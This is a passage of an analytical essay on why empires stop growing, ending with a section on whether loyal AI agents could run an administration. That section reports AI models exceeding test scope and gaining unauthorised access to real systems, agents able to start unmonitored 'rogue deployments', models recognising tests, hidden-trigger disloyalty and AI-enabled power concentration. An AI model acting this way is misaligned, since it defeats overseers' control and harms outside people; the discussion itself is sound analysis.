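Gilpin thought that declining states seldom give up commitments voluntarily, because withdrawal signals weakness, which leads allies to seek a better deal with the rising power and rivals to press their advantage. To test this view, MacDonald and Parent looked for every case since 1870 in which a great power fell in the ranking of economic output and stayed down for at least five years, and found eighteen. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment* presents their results, using "retrenchment" to mean reducing commitments in response to decline.

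Between eleven and fifteen of the eighteen powers retrenched, depending on how one classifies the unclear cases. Over five years, declining powers cut their military personnel by 0.8 per cent on average, while other great powers increased theirs by 2.1 per cent. Military spending grew by 2.2 per cent in declining powers and 8.4 per cent in the others. Declining powers were also 26 per cent less likely to start a dispute with another state, and those in steep decline signed about twice as many alliance agreements as the average great power. Democracies were about as likely to retrench as other states.

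This is good evidence that overcommitment is avoidable, but the evidence that retrenchment restores a state's position is weaker. Six of the fifteen powers that retrenched recovered their former rank, and none of the other three did. That difference could be a coincidence, because three states with the same 40 per cent chance of recovery would all fail about one time in five. States that can still organise an orderly withdrawal may also be better governed, and more likely to recover for that reason.

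Zelikow objects to the use of economic output to identify decline. MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book lists sixteen cases, none of them American or Chinese, although many Americans believed their country was declining in the 1970s and China suffered a catastrophe during the Great Leap Forward. Zelikow would count the periods when a country seriously debated its own decline, and he expects the larger sample would still support the book's main argument. Retrenchment is also a broad category that can include withdrawing troops, finding new allies or reforming the economy, which makes it less surprising that most declining states do it.

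Britain retrenched before 1914 by accepting American primacy in the Caribbean, allying with Japan in 1902, and settling colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907. This let it concentrate its strength against Germany. Such bargains depend on suitable partners. MacDonald and Parent name four conditions that favour retrenchment: capable allies, commitments that don't depend on one another, military technology that favours defence, and a low rank among the great powers, which makes further decline more dangerous. They found that every declining power retrenched when three or four of these conditions were present, compared with between 44 and 67 per cent when two or fewer were.

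They find the first three conditions in the Middle East, where the United States had cut its forces from a peak of more than 250,000 to about a tenth of that by 2024. By contrast, a rising power whose growth slows may expand aggressively because it fears that its opportunity is about to end, according to Tufts University's summary of an argument by the political scientist Michael Beckley. Both arguments could be right, because Beckley's concerns powers that have stopped catching up, while MacDonald and Parent study powers that others have overtaken.

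Successful retrenchment can create new dangers. After Japan defeated it in 1905, Russia scaled back its ambitions in East Asia, settled its old rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its finances. By 1912 its recovery had astonished Europe, and Russia began to greatly expand its army. Zelikow argues that this made Russian leaders more willing to stand firm in the next Balkan crisis, and that the speed of Russia's recovery alarmed German leaders. Both reactions contributed to the war in 1914.

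## What records of the size of empires show

If an empire stops expanding when its costs catch up with its gains, its growth should slow until its area levels off, and the area should then shrink if that limit falls. Most attempts to find this pattern rely on one set of figures, compiled by the political scientist Rein Taagepera. His *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997) traces the areas of large states over 5,000 years, mostly by measuring them on maps in historical atlases. He argues that atlases largely agree with one another, and that relying on them limits his freedom to adjust the data to suit his theory.

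But atlases can share the same mistakes. In Book and Sword's *Be Careful with Rein Taagepera's Lists of Largest Empires* (2020), the historian Sean Manning criticises a list, based partly on Taagepera's work, that includes a Median empire of 2.8 million square kilometres around 585 BC. Most specialists now doubt that this empire existed. Manning also added up the modern countries that Achaemenid Persia once covered and got 6.9 million square kilometres, a quarter more than Taagepera's 5.5 million. Such estimates depend heavily on how deserts are counted. A king who held the towns and roads of Syria may have had no control over the land between them, but a map usually colours all of it.

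### Three jumps in size

These errors are small beside the largest changes in the record. Taagepera finds no evidence of a state larger than 10,000 square kilometres much before 3000 BC. The first kingdoms in Egypt were about ten times that size, and Egypt covered 250,000 after they united. For more than two thousand years after that, no state exceeded 1.1 million. Persia reached 5.5 million by 500 BC, and the largest state in the world has covered at least 2.3 million ever since.

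The third jump, around AD 1600, is less distinct. Britain's 35.5 million square kilometres in 1920 exceeded the Mongol record of 24 million by a smaller factor than the Mongols had exceeded the Islamic Caliphate's 11 million. The clearer change is that the world stopped breaking up into small states whenever a great empire fell. Of the fifteen largest states in history, six existed when Taagepera wrote: Russia, Canada, China, the United States, Brazil and Australia.

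Taagepera links the jumps to the growth of cities, better ways of governing from a distance, and the compass and the telegraph. Persia set up relay stations for its messengers, and China later divided authority in each province among three officials who watched one another. But he also says light cavalry had a crucial effect on the size of states in the Middle East around 600 BC. Easier delegation and better soldiers would both have raised the limit, and we can't tell from the areas alone which did more.

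### A single world state around the year 4000

To measure how concentrated the world is, Taagepera calculates an "effective number" of states:

N = A² / (A₁² + A₂² + A₃² + …)

Here A is all the dry land outside Antarctica, and A₁, A₂ and so on are the areas of individual states. Four states holding 45, 29, 21 and 5 per cent of the land count as 3 states. Small states barely affect the result, which is useful because historians know little about most of them.

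This number fell from perhaps a million before 3000 BC to 9 in 1925, then rose to 24 by 1995. The best-fitting curve is

N = 1300 · e^(−0.0019t)

where t is the year AD. The curve halves about every 365 years and reaches 1, a single world state, around the year 3800. The same calculation with populations instead of areas gives about 4300. A pair of curves that Taagepera adjusts to reach 1 together does so in 3982.

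The recent break-up of empires is only a weak objection to this trend. The curve gives an effective number of states by area of 29 for 1995, close to the actual 24, so the end of the colonial empires was a return to the trend. The population figures are a more serious problem. Taagepera expected the effective number by population to be roughly the square root of the number by area, because large states tend to include the most crowded land. That would have been about 5 in 1995, but the actual number was 15. The actual number by population was about 5 around AD 100, so people were no more concentrated in large states nineteen centuries later.

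Taagepera also points out that many record-breaking empires grew by absorbing nearly empty land, such as steppe, tundra and the Australian desert. States have now claimed almost all such land, so further growth has to come from taking land from other states. Earlier forecasts of when a world state would form depended heavily on the method. Naroll estimated in 1967 that there was an even chance of one by 2200, and Carneiro projected one around 2300 in a 1978 forecast. Naroll assumed that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union, which broke up in 1991.

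The date is worth very little as a forecast because it depends on an average rate from the past 5,000 years continuing for another 2,000, and nobody has given a mechanism that would sustain that rate. Taagepera himself says that all we can do is extrapolate "very skeptically".

### S-shaped growth and two weeks' travel

Marchetti and Ausubel, in *Quantitative Dynamics of Human Empires*, look for limits in the growth of individual empires. They fit the areas of twenty empires, mostly from Taagepera's data, to the logistic curve that biologists use for the height of a sunflower:

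x(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the upper limit on an empire's area, m is the year when growth is fastest, and r determines how quickly the empire grows. For Rome, the fitted K is 4.3 million square kilometres and the fitted m is 35 BC. Rome took 160 years to grow from 10 to 90 per cent of K, while most of the empires took less than a century.

The curves describe growth well, but they give little information about a ceiling until growth has slowed. Suppose two empires start at size 1 and grow at first by about 3 per cent a year, one with a ceiling of 100 and the other with a ceiling of 200. After fifty years, the first has reached 4.3 and the second 4.4. Errors of 25 per cent in the data would hide this difference.

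Some of the fitted ceilings also don't match the sizes empires reached. Portugal's is 13.4 million square kilometres, but in Taagepera's data the empire never exceeded 5.5 million. Russia's is 17.5 million, but the empire reached 22.8 million. Marchetti and Ausubel say that Portugal's empire failed prematurely and that Russia overshot before returning to its natural size in 1991. If an empire can fall short of its ceiling by more than half or exceed it by 30 per cent, the theory is compatible with almost any history.

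Their best-known claim is that empires stop growing when the frontier is about fourteen days' travel from the capital. They suggest that subjects must renew their submission to the ruler once every lunar month, which leaves two weeks for the journey each way. They call this idea a "daring anthropological leap".

The evidence is a set of examples, with no table of travel times for the twenty empires. Persian couriers could reach the remotest areas in 15 days, a message from the Inca capital took 14 days to reach the farthest frontier, and the Trans-Siberian Railway brought Vladivostok within 14 days of Moscow. But Russians had reached the Pacific in the middle of the seventeenth century, long before the railway. The quoted speeds don't fit the rule well either. At 500 kilometres a day, Persian relay riders would have covered 7,000 kilometres in two weeks, much farther than any part of the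 empire was from its capital at Susa. Mongol riders, at 200 kilometres a day, would have covered only 2,800, yet the Mongol empire was more than four times as large as the Persian.

Marchetti and Ausubel accept that the Mongol, Russian, Spanish, Portuguese, French and British empires, which include the largest in their sample, exceeded the two-week limit. They reply that such empires had to rely on viceroys or split into smaller parts. This is plausible, but it turns a limit on the size of empires into a limit on direct rule. Britain already held 23 million square kilometres in 1850, when the telegraph was only beginning to link its possessions. They also say that neighbours contain most expanding states before they reach the limit. With both explanations, neither an empire that stops short of the limit nor one that exceeds it counts as evidence against the rule.

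### An equation for rise and fall

A logistic curve levels off and never falls. Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner (2026), in *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires*, replace it with a curve that does both:

x′ = rx(1 − e^(αt))

Here x is the empire's area, x′ is the rate at which it changes, and t is the number of years since the peak, so it is negative while the empire is still growing. Without any burden, the empire would grow at the rate r. The term e^(αt) is the burden of administration and coordination, which grows at the rate α. It is below 1 before the peak, so the empire expands, and above 1 afterwards, so the empire shrinks. Roman and colleagues call it the "chronophage", or time-eater, and present the model as a quantitative version of Tainter's theory. The solution is

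x(t) = x_max · exp[s + rt − s·e^(αt)]

where x_max is the peak area and s = r/α.

They fit this curve to fourteen empires. Four are maritime: the British, French, Spanish and Portuguese. Six are land empires: the Mongol, Qing, Seljuk and Mughal empires, the Caliphate and the Delhi Sultanate. The other four are Nazi Germany, Imperial Japan, Napoleonic France and the Italian Empire. The typical error ranges from about 3 to 11 per cent of an empire's peak area.

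For Britain, r is 1.31 per cent a year, α is 7.05 per cent, s is 0.187 and the peak is in 1923. While the burden is still small, the empire doubles about every 53 years and the burden about every ten. The table compares the curve from these values with Taagepera's areas, both as percentages of the recorded peak.

| Year | Recorded area | Fitted area |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 23% | 24% |
| 1850 | 65% | 47% |
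| 1880 | 69% | 69% |
| 1920 | 100% | 102% |
| 1936 | 97% | 91% |
| 1950 | 27% | 50% |
| 1960 | 14% | 16% |
| 1970 | 3% | 1% |

Roman and colleagues support their reading of α with figures for the Colonial Service, which had about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900, 8,000 in 1938, 11,000 in 1947 and nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. They put this growth at 5 to 7 per cent a year, close to the fitted 7.05 per cent. However, because small differences in a growth rate compound, 1,000 officers growing at the fitted rate would have become about 45,000 by 1954.

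The Colonial Service was also growing mainly in territories that Britain still held, so its growth does not explain the fall in area. Between 1936 and 1950 the recorded empire shrank by 25 million square kilometres. Canada and Australia account for 17.7 million of that, because Taagepera counts them as independent only from 1945, when they joined the United Nations. Both had already governed themselves for decades, and the Colonial Office did not run India, which became independent in 1947.

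The comparisons for other empires are weaker. Qing spending grew by about 2 per cent a year, against a fitted α of 1.55 per cent, but the increase came mainly from the cost of suppressing rebellions. For Nazi Germany, Roman and colleagues use the square root of national output, which grew by about 3 per cent a year, against a fitted 2.73 per cent. Taking the square root halves the growth rate, so output itself would not have matched. Output is also an odd measure of burden, since it pays for armies.

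### Does the burden come from size?

The burden in the new equation grows with time and doesn't depend on area, unlike the costs in Findlay's and Gilpin's theories. If the British Empire had been half as large in every year, the equation would give it the same burden and still put its peak in 1923. The model has no size at which costs rise to equal gains, so a good fit can't show that marginal cost stopped the empire's expansion. An appendix relates territory to the state's capacity to support it, but Roman and colleagues get the published curve only after dropping the terms that would let a ruler restore the balance.

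The fitted values also make it hard to believe that α measures the same thing everywhere. The burden doubles about every 1,300 years for the Caliphate, but about every month for Imperial Japan. The Caliphate's burden would already have been at 94 per cent of its peak-year level in 622, when Muhammad moved to Medina and his followers held almost no territory. It would then have risen by less than a fifth before the caliphs lost political power in 945. With so little change in the burden, the equation produces an almost symmetrical bell curve.

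Roman and colleagues also smoothed out some sudden losses before fitting their curves, arguing that these reflect how atlases record events. This is reasonable where the data assign a long retreat to a single date, but some losses really were sudden. Portugal lost about 90 per cent of its recorded area when it lost Brazil in 1822, yet the fitted curve peaks in 1823. For China, they follow Taagepera until 1920 and then append the area held by the Republic of China on Taiwan. Taagepera treats the People's Republic as the successor, so in his version the series falls and then recovers to 9.7 million square kilometres by 1950, about two-thirds of the Qing peak.

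They then interpolated each series to produce twenty evenly spaced points. These points form a smooth curve to fit but add no information. Britain has one point every twenty years, including 1940 and 1960 but not 1950, when the fitted area is almost twice the recorded area.

The choice of empires matters even more. Roman and colleagues require each empire to have consistent institutions, expand deliberately, dominate its region while growing, and treat its early expansion as requiring few resources. They leave out Rome because it built up its administration and army as it grew, then plateaued for a long time. They leave out the Ottomans because their institutions changed and they faced powerful rivals throughout. These are fair reasons to say that a simple model doesn't apply. But Rome and the Ottomans are two of the best cases for studying how a large state copes with rising costs, and without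 them the sample can't show that empires in general follow this curve.

Any state that began small and no longer exists must have risen and fallen. A flexible curve with one peak should fit many such histories, whatever caused them. A harder test would fit the curve to an empire's growth and then predict its decline. This would be almost impossible for Britain, because in 1880 the burden implied by the fitted values was only 5 per cent of its level in the peak year, and almost all the information about α comes from the decline that α is supposed to explain.

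### Empires on the edge of the steppe

The locations of large empires may be better evidence of their causes than the shape of their growth. *A theory for formation of large empires* (Turchin, 2009) counts more than sixty states before 1800 that covered at least a million square kilometres. Over 90 per cent arose in or next to the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi.

Turchin's explanation is that nomads and farmers forced each other to unite. Nomads are hard to tax because they fight well and can move their herds. A large nomadic confederation therefore needs to rob a farming state, extort tribute from it or control its trade. As the farming state grows, nomads have to cooperate on a larger scale to do this, which gives the farmers a reason to unite further. Turchin finds that fourteen of fifteen unifications in China began in the north, near the steppe, and the exception was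 the Ming dynasty. Nearly all the capitals were there too, even after the Yangtze valley in the south became the economic centre.

Turchin's finding suggests that external enemies did more to create large empires than wealth and safety did, by making people willing to fight and pay together. If administrative cost were the main constraint, large empires should have been most common in safe, rich regions with plenty to tax. A later model by Turchin and three colleagues supports this view. According to Discover Magazine, it explains about two-thirds of the variation in where large states arose between 1500 BC and AD 1500, and the spread of military technology from the steppe contributes most. In a comment on Turchin's *Can Math Explain History*, Peter Richerson suggests that peacemaking mattered as much as war, because it produced the religions and other institutions that held larger societies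 together.

However, counting only states above a certain area favours dry regions, because a ruler can claim a million square kilometres of steppe with far fewer subjects than the same area of farmland would contain. Open country is also easier for armies to cross. Many of the world's early cities and farming states were near the dry belt, so the 90 per cent figure would be more informative alongside a count of the smaller states that began there.

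Geography also influenced the shape of empires. Turchin, Adams and Hall (2006), in *East-West Orientation of Historical Empires and Modern States*, found that nearly 80 per cent of 62 large empires were wider from east to west than from north to south. Climate changes less along that axis, so an empire's army and methods of government remain useful over greater distances. Rome's territory in the first century BC closely matched the Mediterranean climate zone, and its attempt to expand into the forests of Germany failed. The main exceptions also support the idea, because New Kingdom Egypt followed the Nile and the Inca empire followed the Andes, both of which run north to south. But Eurasia is wider from east to west, which would produce some of this pattern even if climate had no effect.

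### Cost, barrier, rival or chance

A record of an empire's area doesn't by itself show why the empire stopped growing. If its area grows from 10 to 60 units over a century and then stays at 60, the next province might cost more than it would yield, the empire might have reached a desert, a neighbour might have raised a larger army, or the empire might have had a run of bad luck. Any of these could produce the same series of areas.

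These explanations also overlap. Evidence that an empire stopped at a desert or a strong neighbour is consistent with Gilpin's marginal rule, since both raise the cost of expansion, but it counts against the narrower claim that the cost of running a large state stopped the empire's growth.

Differences in how long empires lasted could be due to chance. Marchetti and Ausubel cite a study by Samuel Arbesman, who found that the lifetimes of 41 empires follow an exponential distribution with a mean of about 220 years. This distribution would result if every empire had the same chance of ending each year, about 0.45 per cent, regardless of its age. Half would end within about 150 years and a quarter would last more than 300, even if all were governed equally well. If a burden steadily accumulated, old empires should be more likely to fall than young ones. But the pattern doesn't prove that age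 is irrelevant, because fragile empires fall early, and the sturdiness of those that remain could hide the effect of a growing burden.

Taagepera also found that the median large state stayed above half its maximum size for 130 years, and that this did not change over five millennia. States that expanded slowly lasted somewhat longer, but he found no apparent connection between a state's size and its durability. The lack of a connection is evidence against any fixed size beyond which empires become unstable. It doesn't show that empires stayed within their limits, because a large state with better roads or weaker neighbours could have been no more overstretched than a small one.

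Records of area can show that the limit on size has moved, since Persia held five times as much land as any state before 650 BC. They can also suggest a barrier, if unrelated states repeatedly stop expanding at the same place. To show that a rival stopped an empire's growth, a historian needs dated evidence of the rival's strength. Showing that cost stopped it requires accounts of what frontier provinces paid and what their garrisons cost, and few of these survive from before modern times. The best substitute is a case like Lattimore's Manchus, whose frontier moved when conquest became cheaper, but even there the cost fell because a rival had grown weaker.

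## Whether AI agents would remove the cost of delegation

Governors rob their rulers and rebel against them because they have aims of their own. Several writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have argued that software could run an administration without this problem. They have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and they assume it is aligned, meaning that it pursues the aims its principal intends. A ruler with one aligned AGI could copy it, and every copy would start with the same aims. Human organisations stop growing partly because their members want different things, so an organisation of copies could become much larger before the drawbacks of growth outweighed the benefits.

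### The argument from copies

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applied this idea to emulations, programs that would imitate a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and motivated, then test copies in staged situations and inspect their software for signs of disloyalty. Each copy would work briefly before a fresh one replaced it, so it would have no time to change its mind. Shulman thinks billions of copies could staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with perhaps one copy watching each resident.

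The scheme works only if the copies accept deletion. Shulman thinks some people's copies would, and mentions a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives being replaced by an identical copy. A copy might also accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai (2019) argues that the advantages of size would let companies grow indefinitely if the cost of coordinating people did not rise faster than their number. Large companies can spread their fixed costs over more sales, and monopolies that merge can stop overcharging one another, much as a single ruler of a trade route sets lower tolls than two rulers would. If every worker were an AGI aligned to the chief executive, the part of the coordination cost that comes from conflicting aims would almost disappear.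 Dai suggests that some countries might therefore put their whole economies under copies of one AGI and outcompete countries that refused.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already made many of the post's points in *Superintelligence* (2014), as one of its readers noted. Bostrom added that an AI with perfectly loyal parts could keep secrets better, because it would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe. Such loyalty would slow diffusion as well as cut the cost of administration.

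AI agents could save an emperor a lot. A governor that wanted nothing for itself would need no reward for staying honest, and the emperor could stop rotating governors and holding their families hostage. In Williamson's hierarchy, six layers of officials carried out 53 per cent of the ruler's intentions when each layer lost 10 per cent. If each lost only 1 per cent, they would carry out 94 per cent. With the pay and revenue figures used earlier, the best number of layers would rise from four to 46. The empire would reach some other limit first, because even fourteen layers would employ about 6 billion tax collectors.

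The gain is much smaller in the nine-province example. Governors who kept 30 per cent of the yield reduced the best number of provinces from four to three, so perfectly loyal governors would add back only one. The results differ because Williamson's tax collectors never run out of equally rich land, while each new province in the other example yields less and costs more.

### What shared aims leave unsolved

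The AI researcher Rohin Shah found Dai's argument compelling but raised several objections in the comments on the post. When he worked in large companies, his difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand, not that his aims differed from the company's. Explaining such a plan to everyone might take a great deal of effort even if they all shared the same aims.

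Williamson's formula shows how much this could matter. Suppose each layer of human officials loses 5 per cent of the ruler's intentions because the officials' aims differ from his, and another 5 per cent because they misunderstand him.

| Administration | Lost to differing aims, per layer | Lost to misunderstanding, per layer | Intentions carried out after six layers | Best number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
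| Human officials | 5% | 5% | 54% | 4 |
| Loyal copies that misunderstand as often | 0% | 5% | 74% | 8 |
| Loyal copies that seldom misunderstand | 0% | 1% | 94% | 46 |

Loyalty alone doubles the number of layers of delegation, but most of the possible growth comes from better communication. Nobody knows how much of the loss in any historical empire came from disloyalty and how much from poor communication.

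Dai replied that a company of fully aligned workers wouldn't have to explain the whole plan to everyone. It could adopt what the economist Robin Hanson calls the "divisions" model, in which each division works like a separate company and the chief executive steps in only when coordination would be worthwhile. Shah worried that divisions inside one firm would no longer face competition that eliminates bad ones. Dai answered that the firm could keep separate accounts and close any division that lost more than it contributed. By the end, Shah was more convinced that conflicting aims cost more than communication does. Dai remained somewhat uncertain, because Hanson had also written that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination".

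The divisions model works well for companies, whose divisions can often work independently, and for provinces that owe only a fixed tax. It is less useful in a war on several frontiers, where the centre has to decide which province gets the reserves.

A related difficulty is that some knowledge never reaches the centre. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that central planners cannot use what local people know about particular times and places, because much of it is never written down. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI could weaken this case for leaving decisions to local people by putting their knowledge into a form that a central decision-maker can use. If they are right, AI would reduce problems of communication as well as those caused by conflicting aims.

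But a ruler's subjects hold much of the knowledge he wants, and an aligned governor does not make them loyal. A farmer who hides part of his harvest from a human tax collector has the same reason to hide it from an AI. Cameras and satellites might find the grain, but they would not show how hard the farmer could have worked at a lower tax rate.

Shah also doubted that the argument applies to specialised systems. Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technology, expects powerful AI to consist of many services, each built for a particular task. These services could have conflicting aims, as government departments do. Dai accepted this but concluded that if such conflicts make specialised services less efficient, competition will push people to replace them with copies of a general system. He also thinks AGI has an advantage over emulations, because copies of one AGI could probably learn different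 trades and keep their common aims. An employer who picked the best person for each job would end up with emulations of many people who wanted different things. Shah thought specialised services looked easier to build, which would matter more at first.

Shah's last objection was that laws already stop companies from becoming too powerful. He saw more danger in a government that used AGI to escape its people's control. Dai thought that countries limit monopolies partly because very large companies are inefficient and hold back the economy. If such companies became efficient, he thought, countries that kept the limits would fall behind. Shah asked what would force a less efficient country to change, since it would not disappear unless someone conquered it. Dai conceded that voters might go on resisting concentrated power, but expected their countries to lose influence if they did.

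He supported this by recalling that many people in the West favoured central planning when the Soviet economy seemed likely to outperform theirs. He admitted that this is also a warning against predicting the future from theory. The example shows that fear of falling behind can change opinion, but most Western countries kept market economies, and the Soviet Union's growth later slowed. Shah's objection seems stronger for a safe, rich democracy than for a state that expects a war.

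### Keeping copies loyal

Copies that start with the same aims may not keep them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that an institution run by AGI could probably pursue fixed goals for millions of years if it already dominated the world and had no rivals left. They don't predict that anyone will build such an institution.

Storing the goals is the easy part, because a computer can keep several copies of each piece of data and use the version that most copies share. If each of three copies independently has a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted, the chance that at least two are corrupt is about three in a million. Keeping the copies in different countries would also protect the data from local disasters. An AGI could store much more than a written constitution can, since officials could ask it how the founders' aims apply to a case the founders never considered.

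Even with perfect storage, an AI's aims can drift as it learns. A governor has to learn about his province, and people's values often change with what they learn. AGI's aims may change in the same way if they are not separate from the rest of its thinking. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could often reset its AIs to an earlier state, and have copies that know less about a job supervise those that know more. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies, give each a different summary of the facts, and compare their answers.

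The institution would also have to check the AI's loyalty. It could simulate a crisis and see what a copy does, or inspect the copy's internal computations for signs that it is trying to work out whether the crisis is real. Testers as capable as the AI they test should usually notice clues that would reveal the simulation. But testers can't stage some situations. For example, an AI could behave well until someone showed it the prime factors of a particular large number, and testers who can't find those factors can't run that test. Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising an AI closely whenever it meets something its testers could not have produced.

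They think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate nearly all the internal drift it wanted to. They are less sure of this than they are that goals could be stored, and they have no argument that rules out every source of drift. They also assume dominance, which makes the problem easier because a world government could forbid competing AIs, test its own for as long as it liked, or even stop research that might unsettle their values.

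An expanding empire with rivals has no such freedom. If it spends a fifth of its computing power on checking its copies and an equal rival spends nothing, the rival has a quarter more for everything else. Shulman worried that strong competition could likewise force the owners of emulations to adopt changes that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or altered values. Competition may therefore make it hardest to verify administrators in the empires that most need them to be loyal.

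### When copies fail together

A majority vote among copies works only if they make different mistakes. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting to guard against drift that is effectively random, and note that methods of correcting computer errors depend on assumptions about how independent the errors are. In the table, each copy makes a wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. In the last column, the copies also share a flaw that makes all of them wrong in 1 per cent of situations.

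| Copies voting | Majority wrong, independent errors only | Majority wrong, with a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 1.03% |
| 101 | almost 0% | 1% |

Beyond about eleven copies, adding more votes gives almost no extra protection against the shared flaw. Resetting the copies doesn't help either if the saved version already has the flaw.

The same problem applies to rebellion. Suppose an empire has 100 provinces, and each human governor has a 5 per cent chance of rebelling in any year, independently of the others. About five rebel in an average year, and the ruler can send the other governors' troops against them. A year with more than fifteen rebellions would come less than once in 10,000 years. Suppose instead that copies of one AI govern the provinces, and that each year there is a 0.5 per cent chance that a shared flaw appears and turns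 all of them against the ruler. On average there are a tenth as many rebellions, but there is a 39 per cent chance that every province rebels at once within a century. The assumed 0.5 per cent happens to be close to the yearly rate at which Arbesman's historical empires ended, which was 0.45 per cent.

Real governors are not fully independent, because they can conspire and a successful revolt encourages others. But the differences that make them hard to control also make it hard for them to act together. A ruler could regain some of this protection by using several unrelated AI designs, so that the others could suppress one that rebelled. But unrelated designs may have different aims, which would bring back some of the agency cost that copies were supposed to remove. They may also share flaws if their makers trained them on similar data. The best administration would probably accept some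 disagreement among its agents to lower the risk that all of them fail at once.

### How loyal AI agents were in 2026

The AI systems of 2026 provide some evidence of how hard it is to produce and verify loyalty, although they are not the aligned AGI assumed in the argument. In tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic had switched off the safeguards against hacking it puts on generally released models.

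In these runs, the same model repeatedly exceeded its instructions, as one would expect from a shared flaw, but in 34 of them it did not. Copies of present models do not all fail at once, even at the same task, so the rebellion of all 100 governors is an extreme case.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A governor who attacks a real town because his ruler told him it was fake is not exactly disloyal, so these cases are weaker evidence of misalignment, but they are better evidence of how hard supervision is. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that contained the fourth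 incident. A later search of about 481 million transcripts, partly carried out by Claude itself, found no other case as severe. That suggests such behaviour is rare, though Claude may have missed cases because it shares the blind spots of the models it was checking.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This does not mean that any of them did so.

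Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's tests were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It considered separately misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and listed as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A ruler would find it hardest to detect an official who is disloyal only at critical moments.

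Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it made no redactions.

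The first claim in Anthropic's argument was that its models were unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities". To the extent that the case for safety depends on what models cannot do, it does little to support delegating to them. A governor who is harmless because he is incapable cannot run a province, and the risk would grow as he became capable enough to do so. The evidence from 2026 therefore counts against relying on AI loyalty now. It is much weaker evidence about whether better methods could produce and verify that loyalty later, and human governors never met the standard either.

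### How well AI agents coordinate

Even loyal agents have to divide up their work and tell one another what they have found. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with small teams in 260 configurations, using six sets of tasks and the same total computing budget. In financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than one agent. In a planning game where each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than one agent. Overall, teams performed 0.3 per cent worse on average than single agents.

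The total number of turns T that a team of n agents took, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response, followed the formula

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Doubling a large team multiplies the total number of turns by about 3.3, so each agent takes about 65 per cent more turns. On a fixed budget, this leaves less computing power for each turn, and Kim and colleagues conclude that teams of more than three or four agents have too little. The agents in a team had a common goal and generally ran the same model, so the extra turns did not come from conflicting aims. This is good evidence for Shah's point that communication still takes a lot of resources when agents agree.

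Supervision also took extra work. When agents worked in isolation and nobody checked them, errors in their reasoning grew to 17.2 times the level for a single agent. A central coordinator held this to 4.4 times, but teams with a coordinator took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent. The difference in errors may matter less than it seems, because it did not predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams.

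These limits may apply only to particular designs. The essay *AGIs as collectives* predicts that people will copy a single AGI many times and connect the copies so that they can share new knowledge. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) tests a low-overhead way to do this, in which agents post messages to a shared data store without waiting for one another. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents, the largest number tested, while other designs showed diminishing or negative returns.

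The common store also worked well when one agent failed at every step. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4 per cent with or without the failing agent, because it published nothing. A disloyal agent would be more dangerous, since it could publish convincing falsehoods for the others to build on.

Much larger teams would need a lot of computing. If the formula from Kim and colleagues held for 10,000 agents, the agents would take about 21 million turns in total, or about 2,100 each. A large company might be able to afford that. The figure is only illustrative, because the formula comes from teams a thousandth as large. Still, costs that grow faster than the team need not keep it small if the budget can grow too.

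Some work is also much easier to delegate than government. In a search for a mathematical proof, thousands of agents can try different approaches, and most can fail harmlessly. A computer can check the final proof, so nobody has to trust the agents that wrote it. A ruler cannot check in this way whether a governor made the right concession to a neighbouring king. If very large teams of agents did well at mathematics, that would be weak evidence that they could govern an empire.

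### Whose aims the copies share

An AI administration loyal to a ruler would escape different parts of the agency problem from one that expands for its own ends. A ruler who could trust his AI completely would no longer need the generals, officials and police who can now refuse his orders. Finnveden and colleagues point out that many coups succeed because a regime's own supporters launch them or stand aside, and that a regime that had automated their work would not face this danger. In Myerson's model, a ruler has to give his officials the means to remove him before they will trust his promises. A ruler served by loyal AIs would not have this reason to limit his power, so a small group could govern without much cooperation from anyone else.

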